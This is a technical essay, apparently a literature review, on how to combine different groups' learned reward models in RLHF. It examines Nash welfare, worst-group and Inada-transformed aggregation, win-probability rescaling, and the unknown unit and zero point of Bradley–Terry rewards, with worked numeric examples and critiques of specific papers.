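Here τ is the threshold, b (β in the paper) is the penalty factor for rewards below it, and γ controls how quickly extra reward loses value above it. This is the Inada Reward Transformation, named after conditions that economists place on utility functions. One of those conditions is that the slope becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, which makes the first unit of a good worth vastly more than later ones. The transformation doesn't meet this condition, because its slope below the threshold is always b. A reward far below the threshold therefore gets no more weight than one just below it.

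The researchers tested it on Gemma 2B, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, and chose b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 by searching over a small set of values on validation data. A larger Gemma model then compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half a win, so 0.50 means no difference.

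| Penalty factor b | Curvature γ | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also report that the transformed model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that did not end in a tie. Ties made up 55% of all harmlessness comparisons.

The evidence for diminishing returns is weak. Setting γ to 0 removes them and leaves only the double penalty below the threshold. This version loses 0.04 on harmlessness but gains 0.07 on helpfulness. The baseline gives the two rewards equal weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness would have done as well.

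The two rewards in the formula measure qualities of an answer, but they could instead be the rewards of two groups. In the three-response example with the chosen settings, the total is log(1 + r₁) + log(1 + r₂), which is highest for B. If we multiply both groups' scores by anything less than a quarter, A has the highest total. A also has the highest total if we add six points to all of group 2's scores. A threshold of zero has a clear meaning only if the scores already have a fixed zero point.

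### Combining before or after taking expectations

Both the exponential rule and the Inada transformation combine the groups' rewards for each response, and the policy then maximises the expected total. The resulting policy can give every group a lower average reward than another policy would. Suppose a new response, E, gives group 1 two points and group 2 one point. A policy that chooses A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time gives the groups averages of 2.4 and 1.2 points, so both do better than with E. But the Inada total is 1.79 for E and averages 1.44 for the mix of A and C, so the Inada rule ranks E higher.

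A developer can avoid this by calculating each group's expected reward before applying the curved function. The rule then always respects unanimous preferences between policies, but it no longer ranks lotteries by expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum lacks at least one of these two properties.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, take expectations first. Their groups agree on how well a response meets each objective, such as safety or helpfulness, but disagree about how much the objectives matter. If z_i is the expected reward for objective i, less the KL penalty, a group is satisfied when

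(Σ w_i · z_i^p)^(1/p) ≥ c, with p ≤ 1.

Each group can have its own weights w_i and its own p. The left side is a weighted average when p is 1 and approaches the lowest z_i as p falls towards minus infinity. The outcomes that satisfy a group form its target set.

The algorithm searches for a policy whose outcome is as close as possible to the target set. Suppose the nearest point in that set is 0.3 points higher on helpfulness and 0.9 points higher on safety than the current policy. The next step maximises an ordinary weighted average, with 25% of the weight on helpfulness and 75% on safety. This takes little computation if the developer already has the best policy for each objective, because the best policy for a weighted average is proportional to the product of those policies, each raised to the power of its weight.

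Xiong and Singh offer two goals for a policy that serves several groups. One is consensus, where the policy aims for the outcomes that satisfy every group at once. The other adds up or otherwise combines the distances from each group's target, so the policy can miss one group's target by more to get closer to another's.

Both goals depend on the scale of the rewards. Distances are in reward points, so an objective with larger numbers counts for more, and multiplying one objective's reward by k has the same effect inside the formula as multiplying its weight by k^p. The target c is also in reward points, and if the policy can reach it, the method does not favour further improvement. Xiong and Singh recognise that comparisons do not determine the zero point of a reward, and assume that every objective has the same average reward, C, under a known base policy. But if C is large compared with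 the differences between objectives, the formula is close to a weighted average whatever the value of p.

### Multiplying gains

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the groups' gains over a baseline:

Π (E[r_g] − d_g),

where d_g is what group g would get if there were no agreement. Changing one group's unit multiplies the product for every policy by the same number, so it can't change which policy comes first. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this as a practical advantage, because developers don't have to tune the rewards' relative scales. With a baseline of zero, the rule is also the limit of Xiong and Singh's formula, with equal weights, as p approaches 0.

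The best policy under Nash welfare also maximises a weighted average in which each group's weight is inversely proportional to its gain, E[r_g] − d_g, so a group that has gained half as much as another gets twice the weight.

In the three-response example with a baseline of zero, A and C each score zero because one group gets nothing, and B scores 4 × 1 = 4. No lottery does better, so the policy always produces B. Multiplying group 2's scores by five made averaging select C, but under this rule the policy still always produces B.

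With the average of the three responses as the baseline, group 1 starts from 3.33 points and group 2 from 1. If the policy produces B with probability p and C otherwise, the product is

(4p − 3.33)(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 11/12. The policy therefore produces B about 92% of the time and C about 8%. Group 1 gains 0.33 points over its baseline and group 2 gains 0.08.

A low baseline makes Nash welfare behave more like averaging. The best policy starts to include A when both groups' baselines are more than two points below zero, and always produces A when they are six or more points below zero. As the baseline falls, the proportional difference between the groups' gains shrinks, so their weights become more equal.

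The reference model is a natural baseline. Subtracting each group's expected reward under it cancels any shift in that group's rewards, so neither the unit nor the zero point matters. The rule also searches for policies under which every group does better than before training. It handles unpopular responses fairly well. If the reference model produces response D, which group 1 scores −20, 1% of the time, the share of B falls only from 92% to 89%.

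Park and colleagues mention another version, which measures each reward from its minimum. This version also cancels shifts, but adding D to the list makes the rule choose C, no matter how rarely the model produces D.

The table shows which changes can alter each rule's choice when there is no KL penalty and all other settings stay fixed.

| Rule | Shared change of unit | Change to one group's unit | Shared shift | Shift for one group |
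|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | Yes | No | No |
| Worst group | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average and worst group, mixed by χ | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exponential, α below 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inada transformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash, baseline fixed at 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash, reference model as baseline | No | No | No | No |

Nash welfare ignores the units of each group's scores, so dividing group 2's scores by 100 doesn't change which policy it selects. This means it can't give less influence to a group that hardly cares, which is also the objection to rescaling. The problem is worse when a group's reward model gives every response the same score. That group's gain over the reference model is then always zero, which makes the product zero for every policy, so Nash welfare can't rank them. Developers also have to exclude policies under which two groups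 both lose, because multiplying two losses gives a positive number.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, argue for learning separate rewards and then applying Nash welfare or the worst-group rule. In their example, half the population scores three options 1, ½ and 0, and the other half scores them in reverse. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the options. Both rules pick the middle one, which gives everyone ½, but only if the policy must choose a single option. Tossing a coin between the two extremes also gives each group ½ on average, so a rule based on expected rewards is indifferent between the coin toss and the middle option.

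The paper's main contribution is statistical. Rewards learned from limited data may be wrong, and even a small error matters a great deal when a group's gain is close to zero. The method therefore finds the rewards that are plausible given each group's comparisons, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. The paper proves bounds on how far this policy's welfare can fall short of the best possible, assuming that the groups are known and people answer honestly.

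### Nash welfare in language models

Researchers have used Nash welfare with language models, but mostly to balance objectives. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that bargains over each training update. It is built on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which "group" means a batch of responses to one prompt. For each objective, the algorithm calculates the gradient g_m, the direction that would improve that objective fastest. It then looks for weights α_m such that

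α_m · (g_m · Σ α_k g_k) ≈ 1 for every objective m.

The term in brackets is how quickly the combined update improves objective m, so an objective that improves slowly gets a large weight. If an objective's gradient doubles, its weight halves and the update stays the same. The baseline is in effect the current policy, which changes at every step. For numerical stability, the algorithm keeps the weights between a minimum and a maximum, and once a weight reaches either limit, the objective's unit affects the update again.

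*GTAlign* (2025) trains a model on the square root of the product of user welfare and model welfare. Both measures include answer quality, and each accounts for that side's costs. The product is zero if either measure is zero. The paper reports that higher values of the combined measure correlate with higher user ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. However, the two sides are a user and a language model, and the designers set both scales. In *Balancing Act* (2024), a language model writes candidate reward functions for a resource allocation problem, and Nash welfare is one of three rules for choosing among them. The language model isn't trained on the result.

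Bakker and colleagues (2022) provide a closer precedent for combining people's views. According to Zhong and colleagues, Bakker's team fine-tuned language models to find consensus among people with different preferences, using isoelastic welfare functions. These functions have the same form as U in the Inada transformation, and they include the logarithm, which gives Nash welfare.

### A comparison across countries

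*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares several ways of combining groups' rewards in federated learning, where each group keeps its own data. A central server sends the language model's answers to the groups, and each group sends back only its rewards.

The groups were countries, and the 2,554 multiple-choice questions came from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. For each country, a small model predicted how its people would answer. A two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model then had to predict the probability of each option for "a typical group", or rank the options by popularity. The prompt didn't name a country, so the model had to give the same answer for all of them.

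The researchers trained on the minimum, maximum or average of the countries' rewards, or on an adaptive version of Park and colleagues' rule:

log((1/N) Σ exp(α_g · r_g)).

Each country has its own α_g, which is larger if its past rewards were lower. If one country's past score is 0.1 below another's, its α_g is about 2.7 times as large. The α_g are positive and add up to one, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the exponential curves only slightly, and the rule behaves much like a weighted average that favours countries with low past rewards.

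The fairness index is the mean over questions of 1/(1 + CoV²), where CoV is the standard deviation of the countries' rewards divided by their mean. A score of 1 means every country gets the same reward. Whenever the index reaches 0.9, the adaptive rule switches to the plain average. This threshold is generous, since two countries with rewards of 0.4 and 0.8 would meet it. The index also depends on where the reward scale's zero is set, so adding one point to both rewards would raise it from 0.90 to 0.98.

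The table shows results for the ranking task when the model was trained on a Borda reward, which gives credit for each option the model ranks in the same position as the country does, with the most credit for first place. The first row is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average reward | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
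| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule has the highest fairness and average reward, but the plain average does slightly better for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion gives the adaptive rule's worst-country score as about 0.61, but in the results table that is its average score. Of the four rules, training on the minimum gave the worst-served country the lowest score, though the differences are small and reported without error bars. When the model was trained on two other ranking rewards, the maximum had the highest or joint highest worst-country Borda score. This would be surprising if countries' preferences conflicted strongly, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset may make agreement relatively easy.

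For the probability task, they recommend the adaptive rule with rewards based on Wasserstein distance or cosine similarity, two measures of how closely the predicted probabilities match a country's answers. But this rule was probably just the average for most or all of training, because the fairness index on these measures was already 0.98 and 0.97 before reinforcement learning, well above the threshold for switching to the average. The results fit this explanation. On Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, for example, the adaptive and average rules both have a worst-country score of 0.19 with cosine rewards and 0.21 with Wasserstein rewards.

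The paper doesn't describe normalising each country's rewards before aggregating them. The only normalisation it reports is whitening, which z-scores the rewards in each batch before the policy update. Every country's reward came from the same formula, so the countries shared a unit and a zero point. Rewards fitted separately to each group's comparisons wouldn't share these, and the ranking of the four rules might then change.

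## Can comparisons show how strongly each group cares?

A developer who averages learned rewards assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing for every group, and rescaling the rewards first abandons that assumption. Whether to rescale depends on why one group's rewards spread more widely than another's. The group may care more, or its members may have answered more consistently, and the developer can't distinguish these explanations using the Bradley–Terry model.

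### Strength divided by noise

Let u(y) be how much a person values response y, and let s be the amount of noise in their choices, often called the temperature. The person chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability

σ((u(y₁) − u(y₂)) / s).

The fitted reward difference is the strength of a person's preference divided by the noise in their choices, and comparisons determine only this ratio. If someone chooses X over Y 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one and the reward difference is log 9, or 2.20. Doubling the noise halves the reward difference to 1.10, which reduces the odds to three to one, so the person chooses X 75% of the time. Halving the person's preference for X would have the same effect.

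Groups are harder to interpret than individuals because their members may also disagree. The table gives four explanations for a group that chooses X 75% of the time. The last column shows the average of u(X) − u(Y) across members, on a scale where the original noise level is 1.

| Explanation | Learned difference | True average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every member prefers X, but only half as strongly | 1.10 | 1.10 |
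| Every member's choices are twice as noisy | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Members guess on 37.5% of comparisons | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 13 in 16 members prefer X, 3 in 16 prefer Y, and all choose their favourite 90% of the time | 1.10 | 1.37 |

Averaging the learned rewards treats all four groups alike, which is correct only for the group with mild preferences. It gives the noisy group and the guessing group half the influence their preferences would justify, and it understates the divided group's preference by a fifth.

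Differences of this size can change the result. If group 1's choices in the three-response example became twice as noisy, its scores would shrink from 6, 4 and 0 to 3, 2 and 0. A and B would then tie. With any more noise B would win, even though group 1 would still want A as much as before.

Guessing leaves a pattern in the data. Extra noise halves every reward difference, but guessing shrinks large differences proportionally more than small ones. With guesses on 37.5% of comparisons, a true difference of 4 shrinks by 65%, to 1.39, and the group chooses the better response at most 81% of the time, even when it is far better. A developer with many comparisons, including some with a clearly better response, could look for this ceiling. Noisier choices and weaker preferences can't be told apart this way, because both shrink every difference by the same proportion.

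### Disagreement inside a group

A group's reward model is itself a pooled reward, and *The Sign Estimator* gives a formula for how it weighs members who disagree. Suppose each person scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, with the weights in a vector θ, and the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The pooled weights are then proportional to

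E[v(θ) · θ],

where the average runs over people. For each person, v(θ) is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, and p is the probability that the person picks the first response. Someone who hesitates over most pairs has a v(θ) close to 0.25, while someone who is nearly always certain has one close to zero. Pooling therefore discounts the people with the clearest preferences.

Under pooling, a very decisive person keeps their influence, but caring even more adds almost nothing to it. As θ grows, v(θ) shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of θ, so their product levels off at a fixed size above zero. The paper overstates this when it says that pooling ignores the most decisive people altogether in the limit.

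A united group therefore gets a wider reward scale than a divided one, even if their members care equally. Suppose two groups of the same size disagree about X and Y. Everyone in the united group prefers Y and chooses it 80% of the time, which gives a learned reward difference of 1.39. The divided group from the table has a learned difference of 1.10 in favour of X. Averaging the learned rewards selects Y, although members of the divided group have stronger preferences. The true average differences are almost equal in size, at 1.39 for Y and 1.37 for X.

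### Choices without noise

A different problem arises when a group always chooses X over Y. The loss for each comparison is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward difference. This loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite value of d minimises it. The same problem appears in the earlier result from Skalse and colleagues that noiseless choices are compatible with any positive rescaling of the reward.

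In practice, something stops the growth, such as a penalty on large rewards or a limit on training time. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of d²/2 to the total loss. After 10 unanimous comparisons the fitted difference is 1.6, after 100 it is 3.4, and after 1,000 it is 5.2. A group's influence on the average depends on how much data it supplied and how strong a penalty the developer chose.

Developers can create this situation themselves by replacing several annotators' votes on each pair with the majority verdict. Many projects do this, and it removes real disagreement from the data. Simulated annotators that follow a fixed rule also produce labels without noise.

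### Win probabilities in place of rewards

One response is to stop using the learned unit, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do in a system for individual users, described in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder uses a few of a user's comparisons to infer z, a list of numbers that describes the user. A reward model then scores each response given z. Training maximises the probability of the user's choices, less a penalty that keeps the inferred values of z close to a common distribution.

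Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales, although they give no figures. They explain this by noting that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0. But both pairs differ by 50 points, so the example shows that the zero point is arbitrary but not that the unit is. Doubling the second pair to 100 and 0 would change the unit. The Bradley–Terry model would then predict a different choice probability, but the change would be too small to detect because a 50-point lead already implies near-certainty.

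The way the users were simulated probably explains more. In the maze task, for instance, a user preferred whichever position was closer to their goal. The description suggests that users always followed this rule. If so, the labels contained no noise, and the scale for each user depended on regularisation and training.

VPL's solution is to replace each reward with the average probability of beating other options:

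average over y′ of σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z)).

The result always lies between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to the three-response example, comparing each response with the others. The last column repeats the calculation after adding response D, which group 1 scores −20 and group 2 scores 0.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Average with D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.19 | **0.57** | 0.63 |
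| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | **0.64** |
| C | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Win probabilities keep part of the intensity information. Without D, group 1's values span a range about 1.5 times as wide as group 2's, while its learned rewards span a range three times as wide. If we divide group 2's scores by 100, all its win probabilities lie within 0.004 of one half, so a nearly indifferent group has almost no influence. Z-scoring would restore that group's full influence. When scores are very large, the formula stops responding to intensity. Multiplying group 2's scores by five makes B win, and multiplying them by fifty still gives B, because no response can win more than 100% of the time.

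A developer who wants one policy for everyone would gain little from this method. Averaging the groups' win probabilities, weighted by group size, gives the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative, which is the Borda count again. Fitting separate reward models would therefore produce the same ranking as a flexible pooled reward, and adding D would still change the winner from A to B.

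Poddar and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they don't combine users' rewards into one score. They train a single policy that takes z as input and can behave differently for each user. They are concerned that a network trained on many users learns badly when some rewards are much larger than others.

### What the VPL experiments tested

The researchers tested rescaling on two simulated control tasks. In one, a point moves through a maze to a goal in the user's preferred colour. In the other, a robot arm puts a box in one of two places. They report that using win probabilities improved the policy's success rate. Two household tasks needed no rescaling because the robot chose the location with the highest reward, and changing a user's unit doesn't change which location that is.

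An additional maze experiment compared win probabilities with unscaled rewards, rewards divided by their mean, and rewards divided by their maximum. Win probabilities gave the highest success rate. Unscaled rewards and rewards divided by their maximum did reasonably well, but rewards divided by their mean did extremely poorly. On the box task, dividing by the maximum did about as well as using win probabilities.

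Dividing by the mean fails because shifting every score by the same amount changes the mean, and comparisons cannot detect such a shift. Group 1's scores of 6, 4 and 0 have a mean of 3.33. Lowering all three by six points gives 0, −2 and −6, with a mean of −2.67. Dividing by that mean gives 0, 0.75 and 2.25, so the group's least favourite response now scores highest. Poddar and colleagues call this method batch normalisation. That name usually refers to z-scoring, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but their result is not evidence against z-scoring because they divided by the mean instead.

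VPL's language experiments don't test the unit. In one, simulated users ranked responses by either helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two types of user disagreed. With Llama 2 7B, VPL predicted 76.4% of choices correctly, compared with 47.2% for a single reward model. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so multiplying any user's rewards by a hundred wouldn't change these figures. The researchers also didn't train a language model on the rewards.

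### Probabilities and shares of people

In Park and colleagues' opinion pooling, each person reports probabilities for the responses. The ratio between two of these probabilities determines the difference between the person's rewards for those responses, so the reports contain the same information about intensity as a fitted Bradley–Terry reward. They don't show how satisfied the person is overall, so someone who would be happy with every response can report the same probabilities as someone who would dislike them all.

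Pooling the reports may then discard intensity as well, depending on the parameter α, which sets the type of average. When α approaches 0, the rule takes a geometric mean, equivalent to averaging the rewards as learned. When α is 1, it takes an ordinary mean. Suppose two people report probabilities for X and Y, and one raises theirs for X from 99% to 99.9%. The log-odds of the geometric mean rise by 1.16, which more than triples the odds, while the ordinary mean rises by less than half a percentage point.

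Neither version shows what a person has at stake. A student who would miss out on a grant and another who would be slightly bored by reading about it can both be 90% sure which answer they prefer. Park and colleagues' model treats the two reports as equally intense.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes training several reward functions and giving each one a weight. For any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer the first should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If 30% of annotators choose a short answer over a long one, reward functions with 30% of the weight should rank the short one higher. The size of each function's reward difference doesn't matter, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 100. The method therefore doesn't capture how strongly annotators prefer a response, only how many of them prefer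 it.

Each reward function is then used to train a separate policy. One way to use the policies is to pick one at random for each request, with probability equal to its weight. In the Pell Grant example, if 20% of users wanted the chatbot to mention the grant, policies with 20% of the weight would mention it. No group could get a larger share of requests by having larger rewards. But poorer students would see the information only one time in five, however much they needed it.

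The researchers trained such ensembles on four datasets in which several real or simulated annotators had judged each pair. On all four, two to four reward functions matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single deterministic reward could. A single deterministic reward is easy to beat, because it can only predict that everyone agrees. On a 60–40 split its squared error is at least 0.16, while a single Bradley–Terry reward with a difference of 0.41 would predict the split exactly. The experiment therefore supports using several deterministic rewards rather than one, but it doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry unit contains no useful information.

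### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal the groups

Pairwise calibration doesn't try to recover the real groups. As the paper explains, infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same share of votes on every pair. Three responses are enough to show this. Each population in the table splits evenly on each pair of A, B and C.

| Population | Half the people rank | The other half rank | Response nobody puts last |
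|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| Second | A, C, B | B, C, A | C |
| Third | B, A, C | C, A, B | A |

If each annotator answers one comparison anonymously, the data look the same for all three populations, however many people take part. They also look the same if everyone is indifferent and answers at random. If an algorithm found two groups in such data, the groups would come from its assumptions. It matters which population produced the data because the obvious compromise is B in the first, C in the second and A in the third.

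Linking several answers from the same person distinguishes the populations in this example. Suppose everyone compares A with B, and then B with C. In the first population, everyone who chooses A over B also chooses B over C. In the second and third, everyone who chooses A over B chooses C over B. Asking the same people to compare A with C separates the second population from the third, because those who chose A over B choose A over C in the second and C over A in the third. If people are indifferent, none of their answers predict the others. Methods that look for groups therefore need a record of which answers came from the same person.

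### Response times as a measure of intensity

Another approach keeps the unit and collects more information about it. People usually decide quickly when they have a strong preference, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate intensity. It assumes the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. Evidence starts at zero and fluctuates at random while drifting at a rate v, the person's utility difference between X and Y. The person chooses X when the evidence reaches a boundary b, and Y when it reaches −b. More cautious people have a higher boundary.

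In this model, the person chooses X with probability σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Choices therefore determine only the product bv. Response times separate b from v, because the average time is (b / v) · tanh(bv). The table compares two annotators whose choices look identical.

| | Quick annotator | Careful annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary b | 1 | 2 |
| Utility difference v | 1.10 | 0.55 |
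| Chooses X | 90% | 90% |
| Average response time | 0.73 | 2.91 |

A Bradley–Terry model gives both annotators a reward difference of 2.20, although the quick annotator cares twice as much. Response times reveal the difference in how much they care, because the careful annotator takes four times as long.

If everyone has the same boundary, Echenique and colleagues can estimate the average utility difference even when each person makes only one anonymous choice. They count a choice of X as +1 and Y as −1, multiply each value by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3.0. The weight falls to 1.0 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after one unit and 0.004 after two. They estimate the boundary mainly from the fastest responses, and prove that the procedure converges to the true average as the data grow.

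The shared boundary is a strong assumption. If boundaries differ, the estimate converges to the lowest one in the population, so a few hasty annotators could set it for everyone and leave the most careful annotators with almost no influence. If they set it to 1, a choice that the careful annotator makes after 2.91 units of time would have a weight of about 0.0001, instead of 0.21 with the correct boundary.

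The model also assumes that the evidence fluctuates by the same amount for everyone. If one group's fluctuations, boundary and utility differences were all twice as large as another's, the two groups would make the same choices in the same times. Response times can show that a group is cautious, but they can't put the groups' utilities in a common unit without this assumption.

In simulations based on the model, the estimator's error kept shrinking as the data grew, while a Bradley–Terry model's error levelled off. The researchers also used real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (an angle of roughly 3.6 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry model (roughly 6.5 degrees).

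The improvement is real but small, and it concerns only the direction of the average preference. The target was the average of Bradley–Terry estimates fitted separately to each participant's choices, so participants with less noisy choices counted for more in it. The experiment therefore couldn't check whether response times measure intensity correctly.

Response times are harder to interpret with language models, because a long answer takes longer to read whether or not the reader cares about it. Echenique and colleagues give a correction for a constant reading time and suggest modelling the effect of length as an extra feature. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, though these would be easy to collect.

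### A temperature for each group

Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group when the groups are known. In Bradley–Terry terms, this gives each group its own temperature. Multiplying a group's learned rewards by its temperature would then undo the effect of noise and leave the differences in preference.

Without response times, a developer could estimate the temperatures by including comparisons that the groups plausibly care about equally, such as a sound answer against one that is plainly broken. If group 1 chooses the sound answer 98% of the time and group 2 does so 88% of the time, their reward differences are about 4 and 2. If the groups do care equally, group 2's temperature is twice as high, and the developer should double its rewards. In the three-response example, this would turn a win for A into a tie between A and B.

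This method still rescales the groups, but it equalises them only on chosen comparisons. A group that cares little about the other prompts would keep its narrow spread on them. The method fails if group 2 has a real reason to mind broken answers less, and it overcorrects if that group's errors come from guessing. Guessing shrinks large differences most, so a factor estimated from easy comparisons would be too large for close ones.

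### What the sign estimator recovers

*The Sign Estimator* recovers average preferences from anonymous choices without using response times. It assumes that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, the majority in each pair prefers the response with the higher average utility, though the vote share doesn't show how much higher it is.

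The usual Bradley–Terry loss fits a reward function to the vote shares. The sign estimator instead chooses a reward function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring the size of the reward differences. The paper proves that, under a symmetry assumption, this recovers the order of the average utilities, while the usual loss can remain biased.

Symmetry is a common assumption in economics, but it fails when a small group cares strongly. In the Pell Grant example, the majority opposes mentioning the grant, so the sign estimator would leave it out, even though mentioning it raises the average. The estimator works when strong preferences on each side balance, which is exactly when the majority and the average agree.

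The test described earlier used 200 digital twins. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to another on 43,834 pairs. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and the true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees. It also did better than sorting the simulated users into two, three or five groups by expectation–maximisation, although that method used information about which choices came from the same user. Two groups did better than one pooled reward, but three and five did worse than two, perhaps because each user supplied only five comparisons.

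The simulated population didn't satisfy symmetry exactly, so the method is somewhat robust. However, the researchers calculated each twin's true utilities from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities, with the same amount of noise for everyone. The experiment therefore shows that the sign estimator can approach an average on that shared scale, but not that the scale measures how much real people care.

The sign estimator also can't give a common unit for combining different groups' rewards. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change the sign of any difference between rewards, so a developer who used the estimator to fit a separate reward function to each group would have no basis for averaging them.

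### Data that would settle the question

Developers could separate disagreement within a group from inconsistency within each person by showing annotators the same pair twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first answer. In the opening example, if every member chooses X 75% of the time, they repeat their answer 62.5% of the time. If 13 in 16 members prefer X and the rest prefer Y, and all choose their favourite 90% of the time, they repeat their answer 82% of the time. Including some plainly broken responses would help detect guessing, and recording response times would help detect haste.

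To distinguish strong preferences from low noise, developers need a measure of strength that doesn't depend on consistency. They could ask annotators how long they would wait for the better answer, or how much of their payment they would give up for it. Money would understate the needs of poorer people, for whom each dollar matters more, and waiting is harder for some people than others. For a few prompts, developers could measure consequences directly, such as whether students who learned about the Pell Grant applied for it and how much aid they received.

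The decisive study would collect these measures from several groups on the same prompts. None of the experiments described here did this. Developers would have a reason to average the rewards as learned if groups with wider learned rewards also gave up more to get the answers they preferred, but to correct the width if it mainly reflected how consistently people repeated their choices, how often they guessed and how much group members agreed with each other. They would still have to decide whether an hour's wait, or a dollar, should count the same for everyone.

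## Worst off by what measure?

A worst-group rule depends on knowing which group is worst off. That requires a zero point for each group as well as a common unit for their rewards, and comparisons between responses can't establish the zero points.

### How the zero point picks the lottery

In the three-response example, group 1 scores A, B and C at 6, 4 and 0, and group 2 scores them at 0, 1 and 2. With these scores, the worst-group rule produces B 40% of the time and C 60%. Adding the same number to all of group 2's scores doesn't change any predicted choice, but it can change what the rule produces. If we add five points, the rule produces A 67% of the time and B 33%, and if we subtract five, it produces C every time.

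The result depends on a single number, d, which is group 1's zero point minus group 2's, with each measured on that group's learned scale. The rule picks an efficient lottery in which group 1's expected score exceeds group 2's by d, if one exists. A lottery is efficient if no other lottery is better for one group without being worse for the other. The gap between group 1's score and group 2's is 6 points for A, 3 for B and −2 for C. The rule therefore picks C if d is −2 or less, shifts weight from C to B as d rises from −2 to 3, shifts weight from B to A as d rises from 3 to 6, and picks A if d is 6 or more. Leaving the scores unchanged gives d = 0, and the two shifts give d = 5 and d = −5.

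These are the only efficient lotteries in the example, so the worst-group rule can justify any efficient lottery until someone sets the zero points.

Park and colleagues call a rule translation-independent if shifting the reward functions doesn't change its choice, and scale-independent if multiplying them doesn't. The worst-group rule has neither property when each group's scale can change separately. A developer can make the rule translation-independent by measuring each group's reward from a point that moves with its scores, such as its worst response, its best response or its average under the reference model.

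### What each zero point treats as a fair claim

The table shows the results of the worst-group rule with each of these zero points. The reference model gives the three responses equal probability, and there is no KL penalty. The last two columns use the original scales.

| Measured from | Zero for group 1 | Zero for group 2 | Lottery | Group 1 expects | Group 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
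| Worst response | 0 | 0 | 40% B, 60% C | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Reference model's average | 3.33 | 1 | 87% B, 13% C | 3.47 | 1.13 |
| Best response | 6 | 2 | 33% A, 67% B | 4.67 | 0.67 |

Measuring from the worst response assumes that every group has an equal claim to something better than the outcome it likes least. The result depends heavily on how bad that outcome is. If the list includes response D, group 1 scores it −20 and group 2 scores it 0. Group 1 is then at least 20 points above its worst response whenever the policy gives A, B or C, so group 2 always looks worse off and the rule picks C.

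Measuring from the reference model's average treats the model before reward training as the status quo and gives the groups an equal claim to improvement. Nash welfare can use the same baseline. The rule never has to leave a group worse off than before, because keeping the reference model would give every group a gain of zero. But any bias in the reference model carries over, even if the groups' preferences stay the same. If the reference model produced A 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, the rule would produce A 63% of the time and B 37%. If it favoured C to the same extent, the rule would produce B 26% of the time and C 74%.

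Measuring from the best response compares what each group gets with what it would get if the model served only that group, and the rule minimises the largest shortfall. In the example, each group falls 1.33 points short. The shortfall doesn't depend on how well the reference model served a group, so the rule can leave a group worse off than it was before training. Group 2 expects 0.67 points, down from 1. A group also gains influence if it would love a response that no other group could accept, because this raises the standard against which its shortfall is measured.

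Chakraborty and colleagues use two of these measures without reconciling them. In their theorem about pooled rewards, they measure harm by the alignment gap, which is a group's shortfall from its own optimal policy, but in their worst-group rule they compare expected rewards directly. On the original scales, that rule gives both groups 1.6 points, which leaves group 1 with a shortfall of 4.4 points and group 2 with a shortfall of 0.4.

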